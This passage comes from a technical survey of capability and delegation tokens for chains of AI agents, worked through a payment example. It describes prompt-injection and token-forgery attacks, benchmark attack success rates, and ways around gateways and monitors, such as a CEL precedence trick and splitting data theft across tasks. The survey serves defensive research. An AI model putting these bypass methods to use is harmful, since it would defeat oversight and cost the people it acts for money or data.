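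Prakash also says that nested JWTs make UCANs grow quadratically with the length of the chain. Early UCANs did contain complete copies of their proofs, and the growth was worse than quadratic. JWTs use Base64, an encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters, so each new layer enlarged everything inside it by a third. If one delegation takes b bytes on its own, a chain of n delegations with one proof each takes

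b(1 + 4/3 + … + (4/3)ⁿ⁻¹) = 3b((4/3)ⁿ − 1)

Three delegations take about 4.1b and ten take about 50b. Zelenka and colleagues had already replaced the copies with hashes, partly to avoid this repeated encoding. With hashes, ten delegations take about 10b plus the size of the hashes. The criticism therefore applies only to versions before theirs.

The third objection is that UCAN capabilities are flat names such as `msg/send`, with no way to express conditions, budgets or time limits. Zelenka and colleagues' version already had expiry times and supported caveats, such as one that allowed publishing only on Mondays. It had no standard operators for caveats, so each service had to define what its caveats meant. The current policy language largely fixes this. Prakash is still right about budgets that span several payments, because a UCAN policy cannot track them.

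### UCAN and ZCAP-LD

ZCAP-LD, also known as Authorization Capabilities, chains signed grants in much the same way but writes them as linked-data documents, a form of JSON in which web addresses define the terms. Zagidulin and Caballero describe how the two differ in practice:

| | UCAN | ZCAP-LD |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The subject's DID, with details in the arguments | A web address |
| Actions in one grant | One command and those beneath it | A list |
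| Ways to narrow | Command, policy, expiry | Actions, longer web address, expiry |
| How P gets the chain | With the request, from a store or by hash | Always with the request |
| Revocation | A signed command, sent by any route | A request to the service that holds the resource |

With ZCAP-LD, O could hold a grant for `https://pay.ana-co.example/invoices`, and B could narrow C's grant to `/invoices/118`. P would never have to search for a missing link in the chain. The €420 limit is harder to express, because current deployments do not use the field that the format reserves for caveats, and ZCAP-LD's narrowing rules do not cover the amount in a request body. UCAN therefore suits Ana's payment better, whereas ZCAP-LD suits services that already give each resource its own web address.

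Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) adapts ZCAP-LD for agents that use MCP. It adds a caveat that sets a maximum amount in a named currency, and it identifies the person or company responsible for an agent. It also treats an unreachable revocation list as a revocation, the opposite of UCAN's default. However, P has to obtain the chain from a registry, so a registry outage could block a legitimate payment.

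### Deployments and use with AI agents

UCAN's clearest production use is in file storage. Storacha's *UCAN* says the company built its storage protocol, w3up, on UCAN, and the invocation specification lists Storacha's ucanto framework as a production system. For the new format, the Go package *delegation* (2025) implements the release candidate's delegations, and fil-forge's *ucantone* (May 2026) describes itself as ucanto for UCAN 1.0. Van Cutsem (2025), in *UCAN web site is live*, mentions a research project on using tokens of this kind to delegate access to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

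UCAN's use with AI agents is at an earlier stage. Bucci and colleagues list UCAN and ZCAP-LD among the candidate technologies. In a report their working group approved on 17 November 2026, Zagidulin and Caballero rate UCAN highly on chaining, narrowing and proof of possession, but find no standard way to express rules about further delegation, such as allowing B to delegate only within its own company. These judgements come from reading specifications, and neither report tested UCAN with working agents.

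UCAN's specifications also do not cover who should hold an agent's private key. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend an arrangement like Karp's, in which a separate, more predictable program would hold C's key and sign the invocation.

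## Attenuating Authorization Tokens: limits on tools and arguments

O cannot narrow an ordinary JWT for B, because any edit breaks the signature. With Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs), O instead signs a second, narrower JWT for B, B signs a third for C, and C presents all three to P. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes the format for companies that already use OAuth and want agents to delegate without calling a server each time.

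The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation and therefore has an interest in the format's success. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the current one, version 01, dates from 15 June and expires on 17 December. Version 01 drops several features of the first, so descriptions based on the March text may be out of date.

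### What the tokens contain

S issues the first token, called the root token, to O. O sends S a public key with its request, and S writes the key into the token. O then signs B's token with the matching private key and puts B's public key into it, and B does the same for C. The permissions go in `authorization_details`, the field defined by Rich Authorization Requests, as a list of tools with constraints on their arguments. C's token might contain:

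```json
{
  "jti": "c-118",
  "iss": "(thumbprint of B's key)",
  "iat": 1796397000,
  "exp": 1796400600,
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "(hash of B's token)",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(C's public key)" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "pay_invoice": {
        "invoice": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "118" },
        "payee": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Birch" },
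        "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 420 }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`del_depth` counts the delegations since the root token, and `del_max_depth` is the highest count allowed. `par_hash` ties the token to one parent:

par_hash = SHA-256(parent's header ‖ "." ‖ parent's payload)

The hash matters when an agent holds several similar tokens. Suppose O has given B one token for December's invoices and another for January's, and both allow payments to Birch. Without the hash, C could present its token with either parent. If Ana withdrew the December grant, C could keep using its token by attaching it to the January one.

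For each call, C also signs a proof with its private key. The proof contains the time, a random identifier, the ID of C's token, the tool's name and all the arguments. P can therefore detect whether a proxy changed the invoice number on the way, which it could not do with a WIMSE proof token. The proof can optionally name P as its recipient. If it doesn't, someone could replay it at another service that accepts the same token chain and tool.

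None of the tokens includes Ana's name. Niyikiza leaves out the usual `sub` claim because a delegating agent could write any name there. S could add her name to the root token as an extra claim, which no agent could alter, but the draft has no rule for how P should use it. The draft's sample request for a root token uses OAuth's client credentials flow, in which an agent acts for itself, so it doesn't show how Ana's approval would reach S.

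### Delegation tokens and execution tokens

Niyikiza's March version had two types of token. A delegation token let its holder pass on authority but not call tools, while an execution token allowed both. O and B would have held delegation tokens and C an execution token. A token of a different type from its parent also had to contain a different key. The aim was to stop an attacker who had taken over B from making payments directly.

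The rule offered less protection than it seemed to, because P checked that the two keys differed but could not check that they belonged to different agents. An attacker in control of B could generate a new key pair, sign an execution token for it and pay Birch.

Version 01 removes the two types. Any token can authorize calls if it is the last in the chain, and its holder can delegate further until the chain reaches the maximum depth. Version 01 recommends but no longer requires separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools.

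The advice on delegation depth has changed too. The March version told issuers to allow only as many delegations as a task needs. Version 01 advises them to leave some margin, because an agent that cannot delegate may share a broader token instead. Bucci and colleagues object to bans on delegation for the same reason.

### Six rules for a valid chain

Niyikiza lists six invariants. P must refuse the whole chain if any of them fails:

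- The key named in each token must sign the next token.
- The depth must rise by exactly one at each step and stay within the maximum, which no holder may raise.
- A token must not expire later than its parent or have an earlier issue time.
- A token must not include a tool that its parent lacks, and each of its constraints must be at least as strict as the parent's.
- Each token after the first must contain the hash of its parent.
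- Whoever presents the chain must prove possession of the key in the last token.

For `pay_invoice`, the three tokens have these limits, with amounts in euros:

| Holder | Signed by | Invoice | Payee | Amount | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | S | Any | Any | 0 to 5,000 | 18:00 | 0 |
| B | O | Any | Birch | 0 to 500 | 17:00 | 1 |
| C | B | 118 | Birch | 0 to 420 | 16:10 | 2 |

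At 15:20, C asks P to pay Birch €420 for invoice 118. P works from the root token to the last one, also called the leaf:

1. It refuses the chain if a token is too large or if the same token ID appears twice.
2. It verifies O's token with S's public key, then checks that the depth is 0, that there is no parent hash and that the token has not expired.
3. It takes O's public key from that token and uses it to verify B's token. It then confirms that the depth is 1, that 17:00 is no later than 18:00, that B's limits fall within O's and that the parent hash matches.
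4. It repeats these checks for C's token, using B's public key.
5. It compares the request with C's token. The tool and all three arguments are permitted.
6. It verifies C's proof with the key in C's token, and checks that the proof is recent and names the same tool and arguments as the request.

Suppose B tries to raise its limit by writing a maximum of €900 into C's token. B's signature, the hash and the depth are all correct, but the chain fails at step 4 because 900 is more than 500. P refuses even if C asks for only €420. Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN would allow that €420 payment because they test the request against every limit in the chain, so B's false limit has no effect.

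B could instead change the €500 in its own token to €900, but O's signature would no longer verify. If B left out its own token and attached C's directly to O's, P would look for O's signature on C's token and find B's.

P tests the payment itself only against C's token, so it relies on the comparison in step 4 to enforce the limits in O's and B's tokens. If P's software skipped the comparison or got it wrong, C could spend €900. Niyikiza acknowledges that a service without a correct comparison gets no containment. P could protect itself by also testing the request against O's and B's tokens, as a UCAN service does. That would never block a payment that a correct comparison allows, so it seems worth doing.

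### When is one constraint at least as strict as another?

A child's constraint is at least as strict as its parent's if every value that passes the child's also passes the parent's:

for every value v, child(v) ⇒ parent(v)

P cannot try every possible amount or invoice number, so the draft defines rules for pairs of constraint types. P must refuse any pair that the rules do not cover, even if the child is stricter.

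| Parent's constraint | Child that P accepts | Child that P refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard (any value) | Any constraint | None |
| Range, 0 to 500 | Range, 0 to 420, or exactly 420 | Range with no minimum, up to 420 |
| Range, 0 to 500 | Exactly 100 | Either 100 or 420, as a list |
| One of Birch or Elm | Exactly Birch | Anyone except Oak |
| Anyone except Oak | Anyone except Oak or Elm | Exactly Birch |

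The range with no minimum is refused because it would allow negative amounts. The list of 100 and 420 and the last refusal in the table are false alarms, which block legitimate work but grant no extra authority. Both amounts are between 0 and 500, and Birch is not Oak, but the rules do not cover those pairs. If O excluded Oak instead of listing the payees it allows, B could never restrict C to Birch.

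Text patterns are harder. In the March version, an asterisk matched any characters except a path separator, so `/data/*` covered `/data/q3.pdf` but not `/data/reports/q3.pdf`. One rule let a child extend the fixed part of a pattern that ended in an asterisk, and the draft gave `/data/reports/*` as an example of a valid narrowing of `/data/*`. But the child covers `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, which the parent does not. Since P tests a request only against the last token, this mistake would have let an agent read files that its delegator could not.

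The March version also allowed regular expressions, a negation operator and the Common Expression Language (CEL), which can combine conditions. It handled all three by comparing text instead of meaning. A child had to repeat a regular expression or negation unchanged, and could narrow a CEL expression only by adding further conditions in parentheses. A careless check of those parentheses could be costly. If the parent contained `amount < 10000`, a child might contain:

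`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

This starts with the parent's condition, but CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the second half alone allows any amount below a million.

Version 01 removes patterns, regular expressions, CEL and negation from the core vocabulary. Companies can register other constraint types if they define a comparison that always finishes, never accepts a child constraint wider than its parent, and gives the same answer in every implementation. A service that does not recognize a type must refuse the request.

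The comparison rules are the newest part of the design, and the evidence for them is still limited. Niyikiza reports that a model checker, which automatically searches for counterexamples, has found none with up to eight constraints and eight values. The rest of the formal verification is in progress. The pattern mistake is a good reason to wait for independent checks.

### Why P refuses unlisted arguments

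Suppose P's payment tool has an optional argument, `account`, that overrides the bank account on file for a supplier. C reads an email that leads it to add a fraudster's account number to its request. The invoice, payee and amount satisfy C's token, so checking only those three would let Birch's €420 go to the fraudster.

Niyikiza prevents this with a closed-world rule. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, P must refuse a call that contains an unlisted argument or omits a listed one. To allow any value for an argument, the issuer must list it with a wildcard. A UCAN policy, by contrast, leaves unmentioned arguments unrestricted.

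The first issuer has to plan ahead because, if a tool already has constraints, a child token must list exactly the same arguments as its parent. If S had constrained only `amount` in O's token, calls that included an invoice number or payee would fail, and neither O nor B could add those arguments later. S therefore has to either list `invoice` and `payee` as wildcards from the start or leave the tool entirely unconstrained. Leaving it unconstrained allows the next agent to introduce any constraints but lets O pay any amount.

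As in UCAN, constraints apply only to what the caller writes. If P's tool for reading invoices takes just an invoice number, O can limit B to Birch's invoices only by listing their numbers.

### A fixed vocabulary or a logic language

Biscuit's Datalog checks can express conditions that AATs cannot. For example, O might want to let B pay Birch up to €1,000 and anyone else up to €500. An AAT constrains each argument separately, so one token cannot make the amount limit depend on the payee. O could get the same result by giving B two tokens, but this becomes awkward with many exceptions.

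In return, P needs no Datalog engine, and an attacker has fewer ways to slow it down with expensive rules. Anyone who holds the chain can also check it before use, so C could detect that B's €900 limit is invalid without asking P. C could also read its full authority from its own token, whereas with Biscuit an agent has to work out the combined effect of every block.

The fixed vocabulary seems adequate for Ana's payment and many similar tool calls. However, the difficulty of comparing constraints comes from AATs' own design, and Biscuit avoids it by requiring every block's checks to pass. AATs could use a richer vocabulary with little loss of safety if P tested each request against every token.

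### Why C cannot use B's token

C needs B's token to complete its chain, so it always has a copy of a token that allows €500. With a macaroon, C never receives B's signature, but creating an AAT doesn't remove the parent's signature. Neil Madden (2026) therefore asked on the OAuth mailing list what prevents an agent from replaying a parent token.

Niyikiza replied that parent tokens stay valid deliberately, because an orchestrator often delegates to several agents while continuing to work itself. C cannot use B's token without B's private key to sign the proof. If B's token turns up in a log, this requirement protects against misuse better than a macaroon does, but it fails if B and C share a key, as copies of a workload may under SPIFFE.

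As with a macaroon, C can read the limits that apply to O and B. Niyikiza estimates that each token takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, so Ana's three-token chain would take 3 to 12. The equivalent AIP token took about 1.2 kilobytes in Prakash's Python tests. Many web servers limit headers to between 4 and 8 kilobytes, so the draft recommends sending the chain in the request body.

### Verification without a network, and withdrawal

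P can verify the chain with only the tokens and S's public key, without calling S. O and B can also delegate without involving S. However, someone could replay C's proof within the recommended tolerance of 30 seconds either side of its timestamp. For any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, P must therefore store the identifiers of recent proofs and reject repeats. If P runs on several servers, they need to share that record, so a payment may still depend on a network inside Ana's company.

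The draft does not cover revoking individual tokens. Niyikiza presents this as a tradeoff for offline verification and recommends short lifetimes, ideally about the length of one tool call for the last token in a chain. If C's token lasted two minutes, its expiry would stop C well before 16:10 after Ana's withdrawal at 15:30, but B needs its own token for the rest of the job and could start new payers until 17:00.

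As with Biscuit, P could keep a local list of withdrawn tokens. Listing the ID of B's token would stop B, C and any other payers without affecting O, provided O had reported the ID to Ana's company. Niyikiza suggests that a companion document might define this kind of revocation.

### Asor's delegation chains

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar format for the WIMSE working group. It is also an individual draft from a vendor, Attenu. The first version, from 27 August 2026, described permissions as actions and locations. A September revision replaced these with dotted names such as `invoices.pay`, where `invoices.*` covers everything beneath `invoices`. Both this format and Attenuating Authorization Tokens use signed JWTs, the same kind of parent hash and a depth counter, and Asor intends the two to converge.

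| | Niyikiza, June 2026 | Asor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tools and their arguments | Dotted names with separate constraints |
| Principal and recipient | Not named in the tokens | Named in every token |
| Key that must sign a child token | The key in the parent | Not stated |
| Proof of possession covers | Tool and arguments | HTTP method and address |
| Arguments that nobody constrained | Refused if the tool has other constraints | No rule |
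| Adding a new constraint later | Only if the tool had none | Allowed |
| Revocation | Out of scope | Cached status lists |

The most serious gap in Asor's draft is that the algorithm does not require C's token to be signed with the key bound to B's token. P must verify every signature, and the root token must verify under a trusted key, but somebody who copied B's token could still calculate its hash, write a child token for themselves and sign it with their own key. An implementation that followed the text literally might accept that token. Careful developers would probably add the missing check, but the specification should require it.

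Naming the principal is useful to P, but the algorithm never compares the name in one token with the name in the next. So B could put another employee's name in C's token, the risk that led Niyikiza to omit the claim. Asor's proof also uses DPoP, an existing OAuth mechanism that signs the HTTP method and web address of a request. If C sends the payment details in the request body, DPoP does not cover them.

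Asor's draft is more flexible about constraints. B can restrict C to invoice 118 even if O's token doesn't include invoice numbers. But without a closed-world rule, the draft would not stop C from adding the fraudster's `account` argument.

The drafts also define the claim `del_max_depth` differently. In Niyikiza's draft, it is the highest permitted depth, so Ana's chain needs a value of 2. In Asor's draft, it is the number of tokens permitted, and the last token's depth must be below it, so the same chain needs 3. Software that followed Asor's draft would reject Ana's chain if the value were 2. It would also check the chain's length only against the root token's value, so O could not enforce a lower maximum on B.

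Asor handles Ana's withdrawal better. Each token may point to a status list, and P must refuse the chain if its cached copy marks any token as revoked. If P updated its copy every five minutes, C would lose access by 15:35. This works only if O included the optional reference to a status list in B's token and Ana's company can change that list. For immediate withdrawal, Asor suggests adding an online server like the one in Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), another individual draft.

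*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes another chain of narrowing grants, carried in an HTTP header. Several vendors and individuals are writing similar formats, so a company that adopts one now may have to change its tokens later. Neither Niyikiza's format nor Asor's limits how many payers B can start or keeps a running total of what those payers spend.

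## Systems that track budgets, history and revocation across a delegation

A chain of valid, properly narrowed tokens can still cost Ana money she never agreed to spend. Suppose she means B's €500 as a total, and B starts three payers with a limit of €500 each. Every token is within B's limit, so P accepts all three, and together they can spend €1,500. Even if C's token is exactly right, C could be tricked by an email into misusing it, or into combining two permitted actions into a harmful one. P can't detect either problem from signatures, because it would need to know what the agents have already done and where their instructions came from. Several recent systems keep some of that information as shared state.

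### One budget for three payers

If every payment goes through P, P can hold B's payers to €500 between them with a running total for each grant. It accepts a payment of amount a only if, for every grant g in the payer's chain,

spent(g) + a ≤ limit(g)

Here spent(g) includes payments by every agent whose authority comes from g. Once one payer has spent €420, B's grant has €80 left, so P refuses another payer's request for €420 even though that payer has spent nothing. P must check and update the total in one step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

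*FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data an agent's task can expose, keeps a shared ledger of this kind for all grants derived from one original grant. It compares the total across those grants with the requesting task's limit. This would be too strict for payments, because B's payers could spend nothing if O's other agents had already spent €600. FactGate also requires a person to approve every child grant, so B could not start payers by itself.

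A running total has to be kept in one place. If B's payers used two payment services that had lost contact with each other, both services might show €420 as available and pay it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* includes a proof that keeping unallocated money spendable on both sides of such a break risks overspending. To avoid that risk, B has to divide the money beforehand, for example into two exclusive shares of €250. Each payer can then work without contacting the other, but neither can pay a €420 invoice.

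*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents built on language models overran their budgets. It also provides a budget type for Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or keeps using one after handing it to another agent. This check protects a single program, but not a delegation chain that crosses from O to B's company.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Exclusive shares can still allow overspending when a reply is lost. Suppose two payers each hold €250 of a €500 budget, and the first spends its share. The second asks P to pay €250, but P's reply never arrives. B assumes the payment failed and moves the second payer's €250 to the first, which spends it. Then the delayed payment goes through, and Birch has received €750, although B never allocated more than €500 at any one time.

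Waiting longer does not help, because B cannot distinguish a failed payment from a slow one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* proposes to keep the €250 reserved until P sends signed evidence. This can be a receipt, or a certificate that the payment did not happen and that P will refuse it if it arrives later. Without either, B must treat the €250 as permanently spent. Part of Ana's budget may then go unused, but nobody exceeds it.

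The proof assumes that agents can pay only through a gateway that follows these rules. The supporting tests were model checking within fixed limits and experiments that crashed two processes at chosen moments. The budget limit held in all of them, but none involved a real payment system.

### When the deputy is a language model

Capabilities, the answer to Hardy's confused deputy problem, still help when the deputy is a language model. A stranger who emails B cannot supply a capability for Ana's payroll, so B cannot access the payroll on the stranger's behalf.

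But B already holds a capability for Birch's invoices, and the email may persuade B to use it. *Delegation Without Trust* describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data.

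*DelegateGuard* provides some evidence that a monitor outside the model can reduce data leaks. The monitor compares each action with a capability that lists the permitted purposes, kinds of data, operations and destinations. In one test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did five kinds of office work while reading text that contained malicious instructions. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents also completed all 45 normal tasks.

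All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. The *DelegateGuard* proof shows that a monitor cannot prevent this kind of leak if it ignores content. In a related test, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their normal tasks.

Capabilities explain only part of the improvement. In the related test, a plain list of allowed destinations prevented leaks equally well. Capabilities did better in ten other cases, where an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. They also depend on careful grants, since 30 of 45 attacks succeeded when the researchers added one unnecessary outside address.

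### Bounded Agents: a history for each task

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. When a task starts, the gateway creates a signed record of the permitted scope, budgets and purpose. It narrows the record at each delegation and keeps a history of what the agents do. Before each tool call, it checks six conditions and refuses the call if any fails:

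1. The caller has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within the caller's scope and remaining budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for those exact parameters.
5. The store for audit records is reachable.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

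A scope S = (R, A, D, X) contains permitted resources, action types and data classes, along with a set X of forbidden combinations. At each delegation, the gateway combines the giver's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can therefore only remove permissions and add prohibitions. If X pairs reading confidential data with sending messages outside the company, O may do either but not both within one task. An attacker might avoid that pair by having O copy the data to a file and then send it through an internal channel. The gateway can block this too if the policy lists reading, copying and sending as a forbidden sequence.

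Muruaga proves that a list of forbidden action pairs prevents harmful outcomes if, for each outcome, it includes at least one pair of actions the outcome requires. The gateway refuses the second action of a pair because the first is already in the history. It has to decide one request at a time, or two agents could each carry out half of a pair at the same moment. The list also has to be complete. In one benchmark, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

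Another theorem limits the damage a compromised agent can do. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could cause. The resources that agent pᵢ can reach are

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βused(pᵢ)}

where βmax is the agent's damage budget and βused is the part already spent. Muruaga proves that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), so no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. The proof assumes that scores are the same for everyone and that each agent inherits at least its parent's used amount.

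This does not solve the problem of the three payers, because the theorem compares each agent only with its parent. If B has 0.5 of its damage budget left, each payer could also start with 0.5, and the theorem would still hold even though the total is 1.5. A single counter for the whole task would prevent this, but the theorem does not require one. None of the six budgets counts euros, either. One limits irreversible actions, and in a test the gateway stopped a third transfer when the limit was two. That budget could cap the number of payments B makes but not their total value.

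Muruaga tested the gateway on two public benchmarks. InjecAgent consists of tool calls that follow malicious instructions. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker had already taken over the model.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
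| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, by domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forcing the attack is a demanding test because the result does not depend on whether the model resists. However, Muruaga wrote the forbidden combinations for each benchmark, and a company would have to write its own. Results also depend on how tools are classified. On a third benchmark, two data-export tools got through because the test setup had classed them as "write" instead of "send outside".

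The 60.4% figure is the most relevant to Ana. Those attacks need only one in-scope action, such as paying a fake invoice. A rule against B both reading and paying invoices would also block the legitimate task, so the declared purpose would have to permit that combination.

The gateway took 0.05 milliseconds for a typical decision and 0.24 at the 99th percentile, on an idle laptop and without network delays. The loss of useful work is a bigger drawback. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents under attack completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of their users' tasks, or 8.6 points fewer when the test simulated human approvals. If the audit store is unreachable, all work stops. An attacker can also get around the history check by reading data in one task and sending it in another, because each task has its own history.

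### AgentCap: a token for each tool call

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a fresh authorization for every tool call. The agent proposes a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a separate gateway checks the token before passing on the call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once.

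The policy engine checks where sensitive arguments came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as an email, the engine refuses to issue a token. It accepts the same recipient if Ana named it in her task or it comes from a supplier record that the policy marks as trusted. This partly repairs the capability answer for language models, because it checks whether someone entitled to name the recipient did so. It works only if the policy marks the right fields as sensitive and the right sources as trusted.

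An agent can delegate its token within the same session. For a parent token with action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When C presents its token, the gateway works back from that token to the original. At each hop, it verifies the token's signature, compares the token's limits with a saved copy of its parent's limits, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. It then verifies the policy engine's signature on the original. If Ana's company revokes B's token, C's next call fails.

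Two features fit Ana's payment poorly. The resource cannot change, so B cannot narrow a token for all of Birch's invoices to invoice 118. The budget counts calls, and the rule compares each child's budget only with its parent's. Because the rule does not limit the children's total, a parent with one call could give one call to each of three payers.

AgentCap offers no theorem comparable to Muruaga's. Its guarantee is that no call reaches a tool unless it satisfies the policy, assuming that the policy is correct, the signing keys are safe and agents cannot bypass the gateway. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it with two OpenAI models on the same two benchmarks:

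| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% |

These models could resist an attack by themselves, so the figures are not comparable with Muruaga's. The results are encouraging, but each comes from a single run, and the researchers consulted the benchmark's task descriptions while writing the AgentDojo policies. The evidence on delegation is much thinner, consisting of nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, all of which AgentCap rejected. The researchers leave to future work both attackers who adapt to the defence and delegation between independently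 run agents, such as O and B.

Issuing a token took 67 microseconds at the median, and checking a three-level chain took 151. Since every call needs a new authorization, an outage of the policy engine would stop all the agents it serves. AgentCap's trust scores could also let malicious text shut down an honest agent by provoking three refused requests. An agent starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its score for each refused or abnormal action, so three in a row reduce it to 0.27. By then AgentCap has revoked all the agent's tokens and isolated it.

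### VERA: withdrawing one edge of a graph

Delegations do not always form a single chain. Suppose Raj, Ana's colleague, has separately authorized B to pay Birch's invoices:

```
Ana ───▶ O ───▶ B ───▶ C
                ▲
                │
Raj ────────────┘
```

At 15:30 Ana withdraws the grant from O to B. A system that revokes B and everything below it would also cancel the authority that Raj gave. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to an original grantor. If G is the graph and reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, then withdrawing the grant e removes authority from

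T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

An agent is in T(e) exactly when every path to it includes e. A program can find T(e) by searching the graph twice, once with the withdrawn grant e and once without it.

| Grant withdrawn | Who loses authority under VERA | Who loses it if revocation covers everything below |
|---|---|---|
| O to B | Nobody | B and C |
| Ana to O | O | O, B and C |
| B to C | C | C |
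| O to B and Raj to B | B and C | B and C |

The last row shows why a service must process simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing only one of the two grants to B cuts off no one, so calculating the effect of each withdrawal separately and combining the results would leave B and C active. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

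VERA applies to one permission at a time. If Raj had authorized only €200, C could not rely on his grant to pay €420. The rule also assumes that either grantor's permission is enough. If company policy required both Ana and Raj to agree, Ana's withdrawal should stop B, but VERA would let B continue.

P can check the result without holding the whole graph. It receives a list of agents that lose authority and a list of those that keep it, and accepts them if:

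- every signature is valid
- each agent that keeps authority has a complete path of unrevoked grants
- each agent that loses authority has a signed list of all the grants it accepted, and any that remain valid come from other agents that also lose authority
- the two lists do not overlap, and together they match a signed list of all authorized agents

The third condition stops someone from hiding Raj's grant to make B look cut off. Liu and colleagues prove that lists meeting these conditions are exactly right given the withdrawals P has received. The proof assumes companies do not sign false or conflicting records.

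Liu and colleagues tested VERA by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid grantor, VERA kept the agent active every time, while revoking everything below the point of withdrawal stopped it every time. VERA's rule also defined the correct answer, so this result mostly confirms that the software follows the rule. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations had an agent with several grantors, though Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves.

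Finding the affected agents took 0.17 milliseconds for 200 agents and 2.15 for 2,000. Checking the signed evidence took 46 and 464 milliseconds respectively, but P does this only when a withdrawal arrives, not at every payment. P can keep working when other services are down, but VERA does not cover how withdrawals reach P. If a withdrawal is delayed, the old authority stays in force until it arrives.

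With Biscuit's revocation identifiers or UCAN's signed revocations, Ana's withdrawal would cancel C's existing token even if Raj's grant remained, because each token depends on one chain of delegation. B could then derive a new token for C from Raj's grant. Replacing the token interrupts C's work but makes clear whose authority C is using.

### Work that is already scheduled

That doubt can matter under VERA's rule. Suppose that at 15:25 C schedules a €420 payment for 16:00 under Ana's grant. After 15:30, C is still authorized through Raj. If P checks only that C has some valid authority, it will make a payment that Ana no longer authorizes and Raj never requested. Introspection would not prevent this if P used it only when C scheduled the payment.

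Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe this as laundering a withdrawn grantor's authority. They propose that each pending piece of work record the grant it depends on. The payment could then go ahead only if the system explicitly moved it to Raj's grant and that grant was sufficient by itself. Each service would also install a fence and from then on refuse anything that depends on the old grant.

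The system then reports that the withdrawal is complete, incomplete or impossible to determine. A timeout never counts as completion, so the result may remain undetermined indefinitely if an outside service cannot list its pending work. In simulated runs, scheduled actions still took effect after a cancellation alone and after a withdrawal recorded only at the issuer, but services with a fence rejected them. All 17 test outcomes matched the predictions, though Zhu and Wang designed the cases themselves.

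### Restricting agents before revocation

All these withdrawals begin with somebody deciding to revoke a grant. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose restricting downstream agents earlier, as soon as a security report raises doubts about any agent in the chain. They separate the authority D that an agent has received from the authority E(t) that it may use at time t:

E(t) = D ∩ M(t) ∩ K(t)

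M(t) depends on whether this branch of the work is in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. K(t) is what the policy allows, given the latest reports on the agent and the relevant agents above it.

Suppose monitoring software reports at 15:20 that B may be compromised. Ana has not withdrawn anything, and C's token is still valid. P could let C read invoices but refuse its payments until somebody investigates. The policy can also restrict agents further up the delegation chain. If C reads a malicious email, the policy can limit B's work on Ana's invoices without affecting B's other customers. Once the problem is resolved, the policy can restore C's permissions without a new token.

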